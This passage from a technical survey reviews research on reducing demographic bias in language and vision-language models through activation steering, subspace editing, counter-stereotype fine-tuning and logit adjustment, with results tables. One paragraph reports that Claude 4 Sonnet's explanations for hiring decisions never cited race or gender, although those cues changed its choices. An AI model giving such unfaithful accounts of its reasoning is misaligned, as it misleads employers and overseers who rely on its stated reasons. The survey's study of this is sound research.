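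The commercial models were just as sensitive to the prompt. With Meta's description and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning removed the gaps, and adding the limit on interviews brought them back. An employer could therefore test one version of a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by changing a sentence that seems unrelated.

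Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity explained why the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, but when they deleted that language, the gaps stayed about the same size. A description of Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

The models' stated reasons gave no sign of this. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision changed with the demographic cue on 63 résumés. None of its explanations for those résumés mentioned race or gender. It decided that one candidate's skills from government and military work would transfer to a technology company when the name was Tamika Williams, but cited the same background as a reason for doubt when the name was Todd Baker.

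To find directions for the edit, Karvonen and Marks used a dataset from Alex Tamkin and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). It has 116 templates, written by a language model, for decisions such as whether to hire someone or give them credit. Names and pronouns, or explicit statements, convey the person's race and gender. The templates are about a paragraph long and look little like real résumés, so the experiment also tested whether the directions work on a different kind of text. The edit has four steps:

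1. At each layer, average the activations over all tokens for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number in the result by that number's standard deviation, and scale the vector to length 1.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along this direction.
4. While the model reads the résumé and answers, move every token's activation to the midpoint at every layer, for race and gender together:

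$$v' = v - \sum_{k\,\in\,\{\text{race, gender}\}}\left(\langle v,u_k\rangle - b_k\right)u_k$$

The division in step 2 reduces the weight of numbers that vary a lot for other reasons, and it limited the damage to Gemma-3. But it also means the direction no longer exactly matches the difference between the group means. In the earlier two-number example, with group means of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, about 17% of the distance between the means would remain after the edit. The edit therefore lacks LEACE's guarantee and has to be judged by how the models behave afterwards.

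That evidence is strong, because the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when an alumni network was the only clue to race. The table shows two possible drawbacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the interview rates are for the realistic setting.

| Edited model | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Interview rate before (%) | Interview rate after (%) |
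|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

The loss of knowledge is negligible for two models but clear for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in interview rates mainly reflect corrected bias, since rates in the simple setting changed by no more than 1.8 points. But raising the rate for one of two equally sized groups by 12 points raises the average by only 6, so closing the racial gap cannot account for the whole 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. That model seems to have become more lenient as well as more equal, and an employer would need to adjust the cut-off after the edit.

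The experiments also cover only two races, two genders and one field of work, without detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks edited only the four open models in the table. They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude, but could not edit them.

### A race subspace that depends on the prompt

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success transferring an edit from one kind of prompt to another. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on invented university and job applicants whose names suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Asking the models to be fair did not help. A sentence telling Gemma not to discriminate more than doubled its bias in hiring, and several other instructions made it reject every applicant.

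Instead of subtracting averages, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a whole set of directions (a subspace). If $H(t)$ and $H(s)$ are the activations for two applicants, and $P$ projects onto the subspace, the method replaces part of the first activation with the matching part of the second:

$$H(t)' = (I-P)\,H(t) + P\,H(s)$$

Training adjusts the subspace until the model answers as it would if the first applicant had the second's name. The best subspaces for Gemma had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions and reproduced this answer in about 85% of tests. To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all applicants. They did this at one layer, for the last token of the prompt.

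They measured bias by comparing the model's answers for four applicants with identical qualifications, one of each race. The score is 100 times the standard deviation of the four answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over many sets of qualifications. If the model accepts two of the four every time, it scores 50, the maximum. A model that rejects everyone scores 0, so the score has to be read alongside the acceptance rate.

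| Gemma 2B | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance before (%) | Acceptance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55 | 60 |
| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 64 | 67 |
| Hiring, with the subspace from admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66 | 70 |
| Admissions as a bulleted list, same subspace | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41 | 4 |
| Admissions with race stated, same subspace | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54 | 74 |

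Editing the race subspace on the task it came from reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. The same edit reduced Llama's bias by 32% in admissions but failed in hiring. In Gemma, the subspace from admissions also worked for hiring. But when the prompt gave the applicant's details as a bulleted list instead of sentences, the edited model rejected nearly everyone, so the lower bias score was not an improvement. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average reduced bias about as much as editing the race subspace did.

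Besides changing the layout, the bulleted prompt raised the university's acceptance rate from 1% to 20% and asked the model to "consider carefully" instead of telling it to be very selective. The new rate and instruction may explain some of the failure.

Nguyen and Tan also tried removing the subspace by setting its 500 dimensions to zero. This reduced bias in admissions even more than averaging did, but it made Gemma reject every job applicant. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect in each task.

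It is not clear why Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred so much better. Their models were 4 to 14 times larger, and they edited one direction per attribute at every layer. A 500-dimensional subspace fit to a model's decisions can also capture far more details of one particular prompt, including how that prompt leads to a yes, than a difference between two averages can. Testing both methods on the same models and prompts would help settle the question.

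### Steering only when an answer looks biased

Much other research on steering uses BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. A question might describe a man and a woman at a garage and ask who knew nothing about cars. The options are the man, the woman and "not enough information". If the text contains no clue, the last option is correct, and choosing the woman follows a stereotype. Other versions of the question include a clue, so a model cannot do well by always declining to choose.

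Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a steering vector only when the model seems about to give a biased answer. The method has three parts:

1. Train a linear classifier at each layer to distinguish the activations behind biased and unbiased answers, and choose the layer where it is most accurate.
2. Compute a steering vector from 110 contrasting pairs, by subtracting the biased activations from the unbiased ones and averaging.
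3. While the model runs, apply the classifier at the chosen layer. If it detects bias, add the vector, and otherwise change nothing.

This avoids some unnecessary changes, and adding a vector makes sense here because the edit applies only to activations on the wrong side. But the approach suits BBQ better than hiring, because a single BBQ answer can be biased by itself, while a yes for Daniel is unfair only if Laura would have received a no with the same résumé. A detector that examines one applicant at a time cannot make that comparison.

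Gains on BBQ may not extend far beyond it either. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made separate steering vectors for eight kinds of bias, including age, gender and race. Vectors tuned on BBQ improved results by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on the CLEAR-Bias benchmark, and only 1% on StereoSet.

*DSO* (2025) reports that existing steering methods struggle with tasks in which every group should have an equal chance of being chosen. Its method, Direct Steering Optimization, finds the edit with reinforcement learning, which rewards the desired behaviour directly instead of relying on a difference between average activations to produce it. The user can still adjust the strength of the edit after training.

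### Steering towards exact fairness

Another approach defines a fair outcome first, then works out which representations would produce it. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) calls a distribution of representations ideal if the best possible classifier for it is fair, no matter how wrongly accepting someone is weighted against wrongly rejecting them.

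For a representation with only one number, the condition is simple. Suppose that the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow bell curves with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and that men and women are equally likely to be qualified. The distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if

$$\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}$$

is the same for men and women. In other words, the score must separate qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups.

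In the invented example below, half of each group is qualified and both kinds of error are equally bad, so the best classifier puts each gender's cut-off halfway between its two averages. The last column shows the ideal distribution closest to the original if only the women's scores can change. Closest means having the lowest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

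| | Men | Women, original | Women, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the qualified | 80 | 70 | 73.4 |
| Average of the unqualified | 60 | 60 | 56.6 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Separation, in standard deviations | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qualified people accepted | 84% | 69% | 84% |

The ideal distribution is hard to reach because qualified women's scores must rise while unqualified women's scores fall, and nobody knows who is qualified when the decision is made. Shifting and rescaling all the women's scores together changes the gap between the two averages in proportion to the standard deviation, so the separation stays at 1. The guarantee of exact fairness therefore applies to the ideal distribution but not necessarily to the edited scores. Sharma and colleagues also prove a limit on how unfair the ideal distribution's classifier can be on the original data. In this example, with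 equal numbers of men and women, the limit would allow a gap of 58 percentage points, compared with the original gap of 15.

The method did better in practice than this example suggests. Sharma and colleagues applied it to Llama-2 7B's vectors for the web biographies, using an affine edit to approximate the ideal averages and covariances. The true-positive-rate gap between men and women fell for every profession, often below the gap that LEACE left. Accuracy was 77% to 79% with every method. However, a separate classifier made these predictions, so the experiment does not show how the edit would affect text that Llama writes. The method also treats men and women differently, so an employer would need to know each applicant's gender to use it. Karvonen and Marks's edit does not need this information once it has been fitted.

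### Effects on other behaviour

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the first large test of steering's side effects on social bias. The experiments used 29 directions, called features, in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Anthropic had found the features with dictionary learning, which breaks activations down into many interpretable directions without labelled pairs. Researchers named each feature after the kind of text that activates it, then added multiples of it to the model's activations.

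For all 29 features, editing strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU scores, while stronger edits could make the model unusable. But a feature's name, which described the texts in which it was active, did not reliably predict the effect of changing its strength. Raising the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

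Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", had more useful effects. Increasing either one tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, for example, the second reduced the age bias score by 17%. Anthropic cautioned that it had tested only 29 features out of millions, with ten sampled answers per question. In a limited comparison, it also found that changing the prompt could be about as precise as steering.

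Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects more systematically. They applied five steering methods to three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested nine areas of behaviour. If $y$ is a model's score on a benchmark before steering and $y'$ is its score afterwards, they define effectiveness on the target behaviour as

$$\frac{y'-y}{1-y}$$

A model that improves from 80% to 84% has closed a fifth of the distance to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 20%. Entanglement measures side effects as the root mean square of the changes on all the other benchmarks.

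Steering against bias never reached 20% effectiveness. Siu and colleagues suggest that the models may have had little bias left to remove, or that current methods handle subtle changes in behaviour poorly. The first explanation fits small absolute gains better than it fits a low effectiveness score, which already accounts for the room left to improve.

These edits had small benefits, but they also changed how often Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B hallucinated (produced false or unsupported statements). With conditional steering, improving Qwen's answers on BBQ could make it worse at rejecting toxic statements about demographic groups. Some edits meant to reduce hallucination also changed BBQ scores substantially. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed the most overall, while scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average.

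Siu and colleagues suspect that these side effects arise because the directions for different features overlap, but they did not test this.

In this benchmark, conditional steering edits activations only when a prompt resembles the kind that needs steering. This mostly reduced side effects without making steering less effective, but not for bias. Questions about bias look so much like ordinary requests that the method often edited activations when it should not have.

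These results do not contradict Karvonen and Marks's findings. The benchmark scores answers to individual questions and does not compare decisions about matched candidates. Its affine edit also differs from theirs because it acts at a single layer and moves activations to one group's average instead of the midpoint. But Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects only with MMLU and interview rates, and steering seems to disturb reasoning and knowledge least. Their edit could have changed sycophancy, for example, without affecting either measure.

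### Costs that grow with each attribute

Editing activations adds little computation to a running model. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that developers can build many linear and affine edits into the model's weights, so that they add no computation at all. Preparing the edits takes more work, because researchers have to repeat most of it for every attribute.

The vectors in *Shifting Perspectives* required 300 training examples for each of eight kinds of bias, or 2,400 in total, plus a search for the best layer and strength. In a 32-layer model, the search that Siu and colleagues describe would test about nine layers at seven strengths each, or about 63 combinations per attribute and 500 for eight attributes. Affine editing has no strength to tune, and Karvonen and Marks avoid choosing a layer by editing all of them. They still need labelled texts for every attribute, and more than one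 direction for an attribute with more than two groups.

Methods that target specific stereotypes require even more work. *BiasGym* (Islam, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write 500 paragraphs that express one stereotype, such as that people from a certain country are always late, and uses them to train a special token that makes the model produce the stereotype reliably. It then either adds a vector that points away from the stereotype or switches off the attention components that contribute most to it. One attribute, such as nationality, can involve dozens of stereotypes, although Islam and colleagues report that their edits also reduce some they did not train on.

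Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, edit the activation just before the model chooses a word. They find the individual numbers in it that contribute most to biased predictions and set them to a constant. The method needs a separate list of words that trigger stereotypes for each attribute and model. For gender in Llama 3.1, the list includes "gentle" and "nurturing".

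Edits for different attributes can also interfere with one another. Karvonen and Marks subtract the corrections for race and gender at the same time, which is exact only if the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose their dot product is 0.2, and an activation is 1 unit above the midpoint for gender. The race correction alone would bring the activation to the midpoint for race, but the gender correction also moves it $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ below that midpoint. This error is small, but with ten attributes, nine such errors could add up along each direction. Calculating all the corrections jointly would avoid this problem, but the model might still treat Black women unfairly if it represents them in a way that differs from the sum of its race and gender directions.

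Like erasure, all these methods require access to the model's weights or activations. An employer that uses a commercial model through an online service can therefore measure the gap in its interview rates but has to rely on the developer to make the edit.

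## What changes when the model also handles images?

Suppose Laura's application includes a photograph. The model now receives her gender through her name, her pronouns and the photograph, so correcting one source leaves the other two. An employer who replaces "Laura" with "Daniel" but keeps the photograph creates a contradiction between the text and the picture. Her name also still reveals her gender if a researcher erases it from the image's vectors. Howard and colleagues replaced images with sentences and found that some of the bias also comes from the language model.

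Removing the attribute can also be the wrong goal. A model that describes photographs for blind users should not call a woman "he". If an edit hides her gender, the model has to guess it from the rest of the picture, and a fire engine in the background could lead it to write "he".

### From CLIP to models that write

Early work on debiasing vision-language models dealt with CLIP, whose only output is the similarity between a picture and a caption. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023), Ching-Yao Chuang and colleagues removed biased directions from the text vectors. The arithmetic shows why correcting one side can be enough. Let $w$ be the vector for "a doctor", $v$ the vector for a photograph, and $g$ a gender direction of length 1. After the projection, the similarity is

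$$\big(w-(w\cdot g)\,g\big)\cdot v = w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

The subtracted term is the part of the similarity that came from the two vectors' components along $g$. The photograph's vector still contains gender information, but its component along $g$ no longer affects the ranking.

Another method, DeAR, trains a small network to add a correction, called an additive residual, to each image vector so that a classifier can no longer identify the person's attribute.

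Neither approach carries over easily to models that generate text, because many nonlinear layers combine the image with the prompt. Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, tested DeAR on BLIP, a model that writes captions. They counted a caption as wrong if it gave the person the wrong gender, and as acceptable if it used neutral words. If $m_O$ is the overall error rate and $m_F$ and $m_M$ are the rates for women and men, their combined score is

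$$\sqrt{m_O^2+(m_F-m_M)^2}$$

DeAR raised this score from 2.5 to 8.5, mostly because the gap between men and women grew from 2.1 to 8.1 percentage points. A likely reason is that the captioner had less evidence of gender in the image and relied more on the scene.

### Training on counter-stereotypes

Retraining can jointly adjust all the parts of a model that connect its image input to its text output. Most large counterfactual image collections cover only occupations, so Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, built the CMSC dataset around 18 social concepts. Five describe personality (such as "pleasant" and "belligerent"), six describe responsibilities (such as "family" and "weapon user"), and seven describe education (such as "good student" and "science"). Each concept appears with all 28 combinations of seven races, two genders and two age groups.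 CLIP and a panel of three experts filtered the images, leaving 60,153.

Prompt-to-Prompt, the technique behind SocialCounterfactuals, was used only to vary race. The image generator produced the young man, young woman, old man and old woman separately, so comparisons by gender or age are less tightly controlled than comparisons by race.

To measure bias, Cheng and colleagues had models choose a concept for each face. They then calculated skew much as in the tests of image search, but from these labels. For a concept $c$ and a group $a$, it is

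$$\mathrm{Skew}_{a\mid c}=\ln\frac{\text{share of group } a \text{ among people the model labels } c}{\text{share of group } a \text{ among people whose true label is } c}$$

Suppose half of the nurses in a dataset are women, but women make up 75% of the people whom a model labels as nurses. The skew is $\ln(0.75/0.5)=0.41$ for women and $\ln(0.25/0.5)=-0.69$ for men. MaxSkew and MinSkew are the highest and lowest skews for each concept, averaged over concepts. A fair model scores 0 on both.

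Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced images gives every example equal weight. Counter-stereotype training gives more weight to the examples that the model neglects, in two ways:

1. Before each pass through the data, it drops some images with positive skew and duplicates some with negative skew. An image with skew $s>0$ stays with probability $1/(1+s)$, or 71% for the female nurses.
2. It multiplies the training error on each image by $e^{-s}$. This is 0.67 for a female nurse and 2 for a male nurse, so a mistake about the man counts three times as much.

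An image has several attributes, so the method uses whichever has the largest skew. The table shows results on the FairFace photographs, which the models did not train on.

| Model | MinSkew: before | Plain fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype | MaxSkew: before | Plain fine-tuning | Counter-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | −2.88 | −1.02 | −0.86 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| LLaVA 13B | −3.36 | −1.31 | −0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
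| Qwen-VL 7B | −1.63 | −1.39 | −0.77 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Bunny 8B | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning LLaVA 7B on CMSC reduced bias by 64%, compared with 30% for SocialCounterfactuals. Both figures are for plain fine-tuning, without the counter-stereotype method. The 64% seems to refer to MinSkew on FairFace, since MaxSkew fell by only 25%. CMSC's wider range of concepts probably helped, but the two datasets also came from different image generators.

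Even the improved models still treat groups very unequally. A MinSkew of −0.86 means that the group most underrepresented for a label typically receives it about 42% as often as it should. The question was also odd because it included an instruction to judge each person "based on the race, gender, and age of the face". A model could follow that instruction without relying on those attributes in ordinary use.

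The benefit did not always spread to new concepts. When LLaVA 7B trained only on the personality images, its MaxSkew fell from 2.50 to 1.67 for personality but only from 2.22 to 2.20 for responsibility. Counter-stereotype training on all the concepts hardly hurt the same model's general ability, as it lost at most half a point on three tests of visual question answering.

Training can also penalise the attribute information itself. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a small part of a model while minimising mutual information, which measures how much the model's representations reveal about a patient's demographic group. They report smaller gaps between groups, and better text, in chest X-ray reports and answers about skin images. As with the medical erasure experiments, hiding an attribute could also hide real differences in disease, so doctors would need to check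 the results for each diagnosis as well as the overall gap.

### Editing activations

Steering avoids retraining, but someone still has to find a direction. Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time with Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering*, tried two ways. The dataset version averages a model's activations on examples that elicit talk of an attribute, such as race, and subtracts the average on examples that don't. The gradient version needs only the current image and a list of words related to the attribute:

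1. Ask the model a direct question about the attribute and record its activations.
2. Change the image's vectors $u$ slightly, in whichever direction makes the listed words more likely. With $L$ as a measure of how likely those words are, the new vectors are $u'=u+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u L)$.
3. Run the model again on $u'$. The difference between the two sets of activations is the attribute's direction.
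4. Answer the user's real question while setting the activations' component along that direction to zero at every layer.

The researchers collected 1.8 million responses from LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 to open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the image. The dataset version reduced mentions of protected attributes by 29% overall, and the gradient version reduced them much less. For example, LLaVA's references to race on SocialCounterfactuals, measured by counting word pairs, fell from 790 per thousand responses to 549 with the dataset version and to 784 with the gradient version.

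The results also depended on the counting method. For gender in the same dataset, the word-pair count rose from 358 to 483 with the dataset version, while GPT-4o's count fell from 1,103 to 842. For Llama on real photographs from the FACET dataset, GPT-4o's count of gender mentions rose from 2,169 to 2,800 after steering.

A model can describe Black people more negatively without mentioning their race, so Ratzlaff and colleagues also compared how often responses about each racial group had a negative tone. With the dataset version, the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates fell from 20 to 14 per thousand for LLaVA and from 41 to 29 for Llama. The gradient version reduced it to 11 for LLaVA but raised it to 49 for Llama.

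The edit also removed useful detail. On SocialCounterfactuals, LLaVA named the person's occupation 13% to 30% less often with the dataset version, depending on the attribute. GPT-4o's ratings of whether LLaVA's descriptions matched the images did not change significantly, but a vaguer description can still match.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) proposes a more targeted edit, DebiasLens, which trains a sparse autoencoder (a network for dictionary learning) and adjusts only the features that respond to an attribute such as age. It works on both models that match images with text and generative models. Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest caution, because the texts that activated a feature did not reliably predict the effect of changing it.

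Direct Steering Optimization, the method in *DSO*, starts from the decision the model should make. In the main test, the model sees a picture of a man and a woman side by side and answers a question such as "Who is the doctor?" If only one is a doctor, that person is the correct answer. If both are, the model should choose each of them equally often.

For each occupation, the gap $\Delta$ is the rate of stereotypical choices minus the rate of counter-stereotypical ones. The bias score averages the size of this gap over occupations, so a preference for male doctors cannot cancel a preference for male nurses. The method edits an activation $h$ with two learned vectors, $a$ and $b$:

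$$h'=h+\lambda\,(a\odot h+b)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\lambda$ is a strength the user can change. Reinforcement learning trains $a$ and $b$ with a reward of −1 when the model makes its usual choice for that occupation and +1 otherwise. If the model picks the man in 65% of pictures of two doctors, its average reward is $0.35-0.65=-0.30$, the negative of the gap between the two choices. The average reward is highest, at 0, when the choices are even. Two constraints also limit how many activations change and how far the model's answers can move from the original.

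The table shows results at full strength on SocialCounterfactuals. Accuracy is measured on pictures with only one correct answer, and MMMU is an exam with images from many university subjects.

| Model | Bias before (%) | Bias after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | MMMU before (%) | MMMU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.7 | 15.9 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 41.3 | 36.0 |
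| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8 | 8.7 | 96.5 | 80.0 | 46.0 | 37.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 26.9 | 10.7 | 92.4 | 82.8 | 40.2 | 39.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26.5 | 15.0 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 | 23.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 37.0 | 36.6 |

Debiasing reduced bias in all five models, but its effect on accuracy varied. Qwen2.5-VL 7B had the lowest bias after debiasing but lost 16 points of accuracy. With debiasing at a fifth of that strength, its bias was 15.4% and its accuracy 95.7%, a balance most users would probably prefer.

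Steering methods from text models did worse on images. Adding a fixed difference vector cut the bias of the text-only Qwen2.5 3B from 60.4% to 34.1% on a pronoun task. On a picture task, it cut the bias of the related vision-language model only from 32.7% to 31.1%. The two tasks differ in more than modality, so the comparison does not prove that images caused the smaller reduction.

Choosing at random between two doctors is also a debatable ideal, since the most helpful answer would be that both are doctors. In the pronoun task, the text-only Qwen model declined to answer 45.6% of clear questions after steering, up from 13.6%. The reward may have encouraged this because, as written, it gives +1 to any answer other than the usual choice. The experiments cover only occupation and binary gender.

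### Changing the words as the model writes them

An advantage of editing the output is that it happens after the model has combined the image and text. Before choosing each word, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Jung and colleagues propose adaptive logit adjustment, which corrects these scores when the text does not match the picture.

An image classifier first estimates the person's gender as a number $s$ between −1 (man) and 1 (woman). A text classifier gives the sentence so far a score $\alpha$ on the same scale. Each word also has a fixed score $\beta$ for how strongly it signals gender. Whenever the model is about to choose a clearly gendered word, the method changes every logit $z$ to

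$$z'=z-\lambda(\alpha-s)\beta$$

Suppose the picture shows a woman ($s=0.8$), but the model is about to write "he", which would give the text a score of $\alpha=-0.6$. With $\lambda=2$, and $\beta$ at 0.9 for "she" and −0.9 for "he", the logit for "she" rises by 2.52 and the logit for "he" falls by 2.52. This multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by about 150. Users who prefer neutral text can instead lower the logits of both pronouns, which makes "the person" more likely.

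The benefits depend on the model and the goal. On photographs from FACET, matching the text to the image barely changed LLaVA-1.5's combined error score, from 6.9 to 6.7. Neutral wording lowered it to 6.0, but the confidence intervals overlap. Neutral wording gave a clearer improvement for PaliGemma, another vision-language model, whose score fell from 5.7 to 3.5. A Qwen model's score fell from 2.1 to 0.03 with neutral wording. Neutral wording has an advantage on this measure because a caption that never mentions gender cannot get it wrong.

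Matching also depends on the image classifier, which was 96.4% accurate on FairFace for LLaVA and 93.2% for PaliGemma. PaliGemma's descriptions gave the wrong gender in 4.4% of the FACET photographs, so its classifier may be no more reliable than the descriptions. But the method preserves the model's ability to answer direct questions about gender, with a loss of at most 0.04 points, while DeAR lowered LLaVA's accuracy on women by 2.2 points. Putting the classifier's answer in the prompt instead of using this method nearly doubled LLaVA's error score, from 6.9 to 12.8.

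Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, combine steering with a change to the output. Their method works as follows:

1. Train linear classifiers on the image vectors of labelled faces to find a direction for each attribute.
2. Shift the vectors of the user's image along that direction, away from the person's apparent group. This gives a counterfactual representation without generating a new picture.
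3. For each new word, run the original and the counterfactual through the model. Find the layer, among the middle and later ones, at which the two predictions differ most.
4. Combine the two sets of logits at that layer, with more weight on confident predictions, and choose the next word from the result.

Ideally, a woman's counterfactual representation would be identical to the original representation of a matching man, and vice versa. The method would then combine the same two predictions for both and give nearly the same answer. In practice, the shift is imprecise, and one safeguard treats the two differently because it excludes words that are unlikely for the original image.

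Xiao and colleagues used GenderBias-VL, a test with synthetic counterfactual images, to measure how much a model's preference for an occupation changed with the person's gender. The average change fell from 23.2 to 7.9 points for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 for InternVL2. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and rose slightly for the other two models.

In one example, one of the models gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94% for the original picture and 77% for its gender-swapped version before steering. After steering, the probabilities were 76% and 82%, so the gap shrank but reversed. Stronger steering can make such overcorrection worse. LLaVA-1.5's average bias was lowest at a moderate strength and rose by 2.8 points at the highest.

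Steering reduced racial bias by 48% on average in a test in which models choose the face that matches a description. For "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 originally chose Black faces 39% of the time and White faces 12%. With steering, it chose Black faces 29% of the time and White faces 25%. The researchers set the steering strength using a tenth of each benchmark and tested on the rest. An employer without a suitable benchmark would have to set the strength some other way.

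All these methods except the gradient version of attribute ablation need labelled data or trained classifiers. The table compares these requirements with the extra computation needed for each answer.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-stereotype training | 48,134 images and about 18 GPU-hours | None |
| Attribute ablation, dataset version | 256 images to elicit the attribute, plus neutral examples | One projection per layer |
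| Attribute ablation, gradient version | A word list | Extra runs and a gradient calculation |
| Direct Steering Optimization | 600 examples and reinforcement learning | A small change to some activations |
| Adaptive logit adjustment | An image classifier and a text classifier | 1.2% more time |
| Counterfactual ensemble decoding | 1,000 labelled faces per group | 42% more time for gender |

Jung and colleagues could not include attribute ablation in their experiments because they lacked the computing resources for its gradient calculation. Ensemble decoding slows down as the number of groups grows. With four races, for example, every image requires three counterfactuals. All the methods require access to the model's internals. Even adaptive logit adjustment needs the full set of logits, and its image classifier takes vectors from the model's own image encoder as input.

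### When attributes interfere

An omni-modal model widens the problem because it both understands and generates images and text. The same model might describe a photograph of a CEO, write about a CEO, and draw one. With three attributes, these three tasks already create nine places to check for bias, and because the tasks share layers, an edit for one can affect the others.

In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) adapted FairImagen to an omni-modal model called BAGEL. FairImagen projects out directions for combined groups, such as young Asian women. It lowered the skew in image descriptions from 0.31 to 0.27 for gender and from 0.47 to 0.41 for age, but raised it from 0.25 to 0.34 for race. They also found that counter-stereotype training on another model, Janus-Pro-7B, reduced the gender skew in descriptions from 0.22 to 0.02, but the balance between men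 and women became slightly worse when the model generated images of people.

They attribute such trade-offs to interference between the directions for different attributes. This is plausible because overlapping directions cannot change independently, but other causes are possible, such as differences in the training images. Applying each correction alone and then all of them together would show how much of the damage comes from combining them.

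### OmniDebias

The proposed alternative, OmniDebias, aims to remove what different stereotypes have in common. It starts with how a model represents the change from a man to a woman in each occupation. If the model represented gender the same way in every occupation, the shift from "male CEO" to "female CEO" would equal the shift from "male nurse" to "female nurse". In Janus, the shifts for different contexts deviated from the average by about 30° across three attributes and three tasks. OmniDebias treats these deviations as bias and the average shift as legitimate knowledge about gender.

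An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference from earlier methods. Suppose the shift is $(2,1)$ for CEOs and $(2,-1)$ for nurses. The average is $(2,0)$, and each shift points about 27° away from it.

| | Shift for CEOs | Shift for nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Average gender direction removed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Deviations removed, as in OmniDebias | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

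Removing the average gender direction leaves exactly the part that depends on the job. OmniDebias removes that part and keeps the rest. The full procedure has five steps, and the first four take place at each layer:

1. For every attribute $a$, task $m$ and context $c$, compute the shift $\Delta_{m,a}(c)$ between two groups. Subtract the average over contexts:

$$\delta_{m,a}(c)=\Delta_{m,a}(c)-\overline{\Delta}_{m,a}$$

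2. Find the main directions that distinguish the contexts themselves, such as CEO and nurse, and remove them from the deviations. This reduces the risk of deleting what the model knows about the jobs.
3. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. Keep the top three for each attribute and task.
4. Pool these directions, first across attributes within each task and then across tasks, using the same decomposition. For Janus, this leaves three shared directions, which form the columns of a matrix $\Phi$.
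5. Change the weights $W$ that write to the residual stream, so that they can no longer write along those directions:

$$W'=(I-\Phi\Phi^\top)\,W$$

The edit happens once and adds no computation afterwards. A second version instead fine-tunes the model, penalising the proportion of each activation that lies along the shared directions. It recomputes those directions before each pass through the data.

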